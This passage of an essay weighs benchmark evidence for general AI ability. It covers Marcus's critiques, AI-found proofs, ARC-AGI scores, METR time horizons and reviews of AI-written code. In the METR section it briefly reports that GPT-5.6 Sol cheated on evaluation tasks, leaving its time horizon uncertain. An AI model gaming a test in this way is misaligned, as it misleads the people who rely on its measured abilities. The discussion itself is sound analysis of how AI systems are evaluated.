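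The distinction is right, and the Winograd story shows why critics sometimes have to change the test. But if Marcus's explanation is correct, models should do clearly worse on fresh examples of the same kind. The leading models of 2024 did hardly any worse on fresh school arithmetic problems. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, got a similar result in a small trial for *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*. He gave OpenAI's o1 the requests that GPT-4o had got wrong when Marcus tried them, and o1 made none of the same mistakes. It listed all 50 US states, where GPT-4o had left some out. Marcus had also asked for the number of vowels in the names of Canadian provinces, and o1 managed the same task with the states. That is only one variation, but it is the kind Marcus had said models get wrong.

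### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematical reasoning was on Marcus and Davis's list of weaknesses, and in 2026 it became the clearest case of AI overcoming a whole class of errors. In March the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. "It seems that I'll have to revise my opinions", he wrote in a note quoted by Willison (2026). In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list the results that followed, which were the refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and hundreds of other solutions in October. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that language models can now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of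 mathematics". They were protesting against the conduct of AI companies, so they had little reason to exaggerate what the companies' models can do.

The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, followed on 20 November. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that none of the others lies more than 1/2 from the line, and AI had already reduced that limit to 3/8, as Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved a generalised version of the hypothesis with Claude. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The communities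 that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, mathlib, have verified the proof, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Contamination can't explain results like these, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written, though it may have learned useful techniques from old papers, as mathematicians do. Shortcuts can't explain them either. A system can choose the right answer on a multiple-choice exam for the wrong reason, but Lean rejects a proof if any step fails to follow. People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and assumes nothing improper. Once they have, there is almost no chance that the system passed without finding a valid proof.

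A company could still try hundreds of open problems and announce only the ones that turned out to be easy for AI. The Riemann hypothesis is a good answer to this worry. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, as saying that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign more than any other problem. Yudkowsky adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

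### What Marcus says now

Marcus calls the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he compares it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a special-purpose use of brute force that did not generalise to much else. He points out that Alpöge guided Claude for months, that the argument fills 250,000 pages, and that it relied on Lean and on mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, which have no counterpart in medicine or business.

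The complaint about length was soon out of date. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines by 26 November. De Toffoli and Duede object more generally that a proof should give people understanding. That raises a serious question about what mathematics is for, but even a hard-to-read proof can show that the system that found it can solve hard problems. Alpöge's guidance is a better reason for caution about the Riemann result.

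The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of the case, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude to write software and answer questions about almost anything. Marcus has a stronger argument that AI has advanced most where a computer can check the answer. A proof checker can grade as many attempts as a model makes, much as the rules of Go let AlphaGo practise without limit, and Marcus and Davis had allowed in 2019 for tasks where developers can create their own data. Yudkowsky partly agrees. He expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", but he thinks that includes improving AI. A sceptic can accept every one of these proofs and still doubt that they are much evidence of how AI would perform on a hospital ward, where the right answer may never become clear.

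Marcus's second defence is that deep learning did not produce the gains alone. In April 2026, he described Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the biggest advance in AI since the LLM, in an article of that title. The agent's leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, mostly hand-written if-then rules. He therefore called the agent "neurosymbolic", a combination of neural networks and explicit rules, and claimed "massive vindication".

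The leak shows that Claude Code is a hybrid, but not how much of its ability comes from the rules. To find out, someone would have to run the same rules with an older language model, and the newest model with much simpler rules. Marcus and Davis also recommended a different kind of hybrid in their book, one with built-in knowledge of time, space and causality. Marcus accepts that AI still needs to move towards knowledge, reasoning and models of the world. If he is right, AI has come this far without much of what he and Davis considered necessary.

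By November 2026 he was putting much of his emphasis on money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he argues that models are expensive to train, still unreliable, and may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He may be right, but a company can lose money on a very capable model. Over the same period, people underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that the public and expert forecasters had both been too cautious, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. The inference claim doesn't require treating each narrow success as no evidence at all, and anyone who did so would have forecast badly.

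### The bet

Marcus has also committed to a test in advance, which is the best answer to the charge that he moves the goalposts. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published the terms of a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if judges they both accept decide that AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000, so he should take the bet only if he is at least 91 percent sure of winning.

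Seven of the tasks are:

- follow a new film and explain its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert
- convert ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

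The other three tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. Brundage can miss only two tasks and still win, so he needs AI to complete at least one of these three even if it completes the other seven. The Riemann proof might have been a candidate for the scientific discovery, but Alpöge was closely involved. The judges would also have to decide whether a proof in pure mathematics is "paradigm-shifting", as the terms require.

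Davis devised the proof-conversion task and later helped make it more precise. An AI program would have to succeed on all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers could rely only on results already in formal libraries or available from a limited amount of extra reading.

The bet is still open. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83 percent chance of winning overall, but that was long before the results of 2026. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. But the terms allow any kind of AI system, so Marcus could lose the bet and still maintain that deep learning alone had not won it.

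## When a benchmark is saturated, what has been learned about general ability?

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. The best-known case is MMLU, which has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. Random guessing scores 25 percent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and the leading models had passed 90 percent by early 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a score in the low nineties may be about as high as a well-informed system can get.

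Researchers responded with harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam, released in January 2025, has 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of the time, and at first no model reached 10 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5 percent that November. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports 46.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced. That score is well short of saturation, but the testing company Artificial Analysis already lists the exam as a legacy test in its methods guide, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond instead. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

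Part of this speed comes from the way scores behave. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models using a standard formula from educational testing. In its simplest form it is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the test's difficulty, on the same scale. If a model improves from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it, its score rises from 27 to 73 percent. Another two units bring it to 95 percent, and two more to 99. These equal gains in ability add 46, 22 and 4 points. A model's score can therefore climb steeply or level off near the top while its ability improves at a steady rate.

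A model may reach the top of a benchmark because it has the ability the test's designers wanted to measure, because the test was weak and a lesser ability was enough, or because its developers trained it for the test on similar questions, even without leaked answers. All of these explanations can be partly true at once. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by writing a new test of the same ability in a different form. A model that has the ability should do well immediately, while one that relied on weak questions or practice should do much worse.

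### ARC-AGI

The designers of ARC-AGI have carried out this check twice. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first version in 2019. He defined general intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at one task is poor evidence of general intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data.

In each puzzle, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require only ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and that a shape can have an inside, and no language or factual knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent.

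AI scores rose slowly at first. The winner of a 2020 contest got about 20 percent with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, and GPT-4o got about 5 percent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with much more computing power. Unlike GPT-4o, o3 worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that language models without such reasoning still did poorly on the original puzzles in March 2026, despite years of growth in training data. The jump therefore reflected a real advance that extra data alone had not produced.

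But very small programs also did surprisingly well. Chollet and colleagues describe a network with 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, and another with 76,000 that scored 20 percent without any training before it saw the puzzle. Neither can hold a conversation or write a program, so a moderate score is weak evidence of general ability.

The table gives leading scores for each version. The scores come from different question sets and setups, so they show the pace of change better than the exact level.

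| Version | What the test taker must do | Leading AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from example grids | 20% in 2020; 87.5% in December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infer several rules that interact | Under 5% at release; 54% in late 2025; 91.25% in December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5% at release; 7.8% in July 2026; 99.9% in September |

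ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but required longer reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The low scores at release showed that success on ARC-AGI-1 had not carried over to harder puzzles of the same type. By late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31 percent, or 54 percent with software from the start-up Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in this year's competition passed 85 percent on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's system was in the lead at 91.25 percent, compared with a winning score of 24 percent a year earlier.

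The foundation thinks some of the progress on the first two versions came from practice. When it tested Gemini 3, its prompt gave the grids as numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, which is unsurprising because hundreds are public. A developer could go much further and have a model invent, solve and train on millions of similar puzzles. The colour references don't show whether any developer did this or how much it raised scores.

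### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The foundation keeps the scoring games private and deliberately made them unlike the public samples. It describes them as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

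Players who learn quickly score higher. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* moves and the model takes *m*, the model scores (h/m)² for that level, with a cap for unusually fast play. A model that needs ten times as many moves as a person scores 1 percent. A model that finished every level in three times as many moves as a person would score only 11 percent overall, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed most levels.

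Even allowing for that, the models of early 2026 were bad at these games. Claude Opus 4.6 led at release with 0.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features.

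Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the difference to the software. OpenAI had complained in July that the usual setup was holding its models back. The two settings in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. OpenAI's argument is stronger, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago and neither setting contains any hint about the games.

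In the foundation's trials, a harness built for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Astra's memory features, by contrast, helped across the whole private set, and Astra's lower score was still more than a hundred times the best result at release.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its highest reasoning setting and with the memory features, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This result is more convincing because the foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could finish the games, and had tried to design a test on which they would. People were still far cheaper, since the foundation paid them about $13 a game before bonuses, while the 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each.

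Faisal reports that by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with the memory features, and Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 percent. The foundation does not call either result proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games are closed systems in Marcus and Davis's sense, though the player has to discover the rules. Unlike AlphaGo, which practised a single known game, Astra learned unfamiliar ones within a few dozen or a few hundred moves. That is a much broader skill, but still some way short of what city driving requires. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of whether models can invent new ideas, in early 2027.

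Models have saturated each version of ARC faster than the one before, in about five years, 21 months and six months. General ability would produce that pattern, but so would developers learning to target ARC sooner. Scores at release are better evidence of general ability, because developers have not had time to prepare for the new version. These scores were close to zero on both later versions, so in 2025 and again in early 2026, models' scores on the previous version had overstated how general they were.

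### Do scores on different tests rise together?

ARC is only one family of puzzles. If ability is general, scores on unrelated tests should also rise together, and to a large extent they do. In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed the scores of many models on many benchmarks using principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying quantities that best account for a table of numbers. One component dominated, and models high on it tended to do well on everything. Models high on the second component, which Burnham called "Claudiness", were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models then were.

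Epoch also combines benchmark results into a single index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 led in software with 167. The six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software scores is small compared with its 16-point overall gain over GPT-5, which Epoch set at 150 when it fixed the scale. Astra was therefore stronger in mathematics than in software, but it had improved in both.

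Some of this agreement would appear even without a common ability. Suppose a company's models score 30, 60 and 90 percent on mathematics in three successive years, and 20, 50 and 80 percent on programming. The correlation is perfect, but the company may have trained the two skills separately, with different data and staff. More money and time would have raised both scores. Comparing models from the same year removes some of this effect, though companies also tend to work on the same popular benchmarks.

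A common factor also covers only the tasks that went into it. If a coach timed a hundred athletes over ten running distances, he would find a strong common factor, but he would not learn who could swim. Nearly all AI benchmarks consist of tasks that someone can present on a screen and score soon afterwards. Their common factor is good evidence of generality among such tasks, which are many and valuable but do not include work such as caring for a patient over several months.

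Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define generality in a way that makes the difficulty precise. It is a model's expected score over a whole environment of tasks:

generality = E[f(t)], for tasks t drawn from Q

Here *f(t)* is the model's score on task *t*, and *Q* gives the probability of meeting each task. A benchmark average equals this number only if its questions are a fair sample of *Q*, and nobody knows *Q* for the open world.

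Dhar and colleagues also compared ARC-AGI scores with LMArena, the user-vote ranking formerly called Chatbot Arena, and found that a model ahead on one was not necessarily ahead on the other. They take this as a sign that intelligence tests predict usefulness poorly. But votes depend partly on style, and a model can be good at puzzles without writing pleasantly. The disagreement shows that a single score is a poor guide to everything users want, but not which of the two is the worse measure of ability.

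### Measures closer to real work

METR's time horizon has a more concrete meaning than an index score. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that take them from seconds to many hours. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, estimates of its time horizon range from 11 to more than 270 hours, so this measure too has become hard to interpret at the high end.

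A model with an 11-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that it can replace someone for 11 hours. Margondai and colleagues note that the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time is roughly four times shorter. Ability can also differ greatly between fields even when it is improving at similar rates. In 2025 METR found broadly similar growth in several fields outside software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

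METR tested the automatic scoring in a study published in March 2026. It asked four maintainers, who decide what code goes into open-source projects, to review 296 pieces of code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR adjusted for this strictness and still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI code that had passed the automatic tests. On average, their approval rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

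Some of the rejected code broke other parts of the program, and some was simply badly written. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may have changed since. They also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer normally would. The study is therefore better evidence about how reliably passing tests indicates acceptable code than about what an agent could achieve with a reviewer's help.

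### What the critics and the optimists conclude

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that many prominent benchmarks do little except mislead the public and strengthen the companies that top them. Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that OpenAI and Epoch kept the partnership quiet until OpenAI advertised o3's score. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that Llama 4's results were "fudged a little bit".

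These are good reasons to distrust a company's own figures. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent on FrontierMath, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had announced, though the two tests did not use quite the same model, problems or computing power. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't show that the underlying progress is false. The ARC Prize Foundation sells no language model and wanted a test that would be hard for AI, yet scores on it rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100. Branford and Kraft concede that the field has no better alternative to benchmarks yet.

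Mitchell accepts that the abilities are considerable but thinks people misjudge how uneven they are. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), she observes that a person with one skill often has similar skills, while an AI system can solve advanced mathematics and fail at something elementary. She cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. One problem mentioned that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average, which does not affect how many he picked. Every model they tested did substantially worse on problems like this.

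That study used models that are now old, but newer models are still uneven. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across families of four related prompts.

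Most of that fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The result matters to anyone who needs a long run of correct answers, but it doesn't suggest that the models are hopeless at easy tasks. Their weaknesses are also fairly specific, since mistakes in visual perception made up 73 percent of the errors across the 18 models tested.

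Mitchell's distinction between tasks and jobs is a harder objection to answer. A radiologist does more than classify images, and benchmarks leave out much of the work of connecting tasks and adapting to change. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. The shortage is strong evidence against predicting employment from test scores, but weaker evidence about AI's ability, since law, cost and demand also determine whom hospitals hire.

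People who take benchmarks more seriously can point to the breadth of the gains. Margondai and colleagues discount results that companies graded themselves, and still find that AI passed expert baselines in fields as different as graduate-level science and competition mathematics. In late 2023, specialists scored 65 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, and the best model scored 39 percent. Models passed the specialists within about a year. A weak test or targeted practice could explain one such result, but it is much less likely that every test in every field was weak in the same way, particularly when some used new problems.

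Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, replies that a system's success on a problem doesn't show how the system solved it. A method that works only on that test may give the same answer as a general one. He is right that success can't prove generality, but it can still be strong evidence. The more kinds of test a system passes, the more special methods are needed to explain its success, and a single broad ability becomes the simpler explanation for at least part of it.

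That argument has limits when models are given work outside the tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models at the top of its index. Epoch is one research organisation with one kind of work, and a model can miss an employer's standard and still do much of the job. But Epoch built the index and also set the tasks, and a top score on the index still did not mean that a model could replace its staff.
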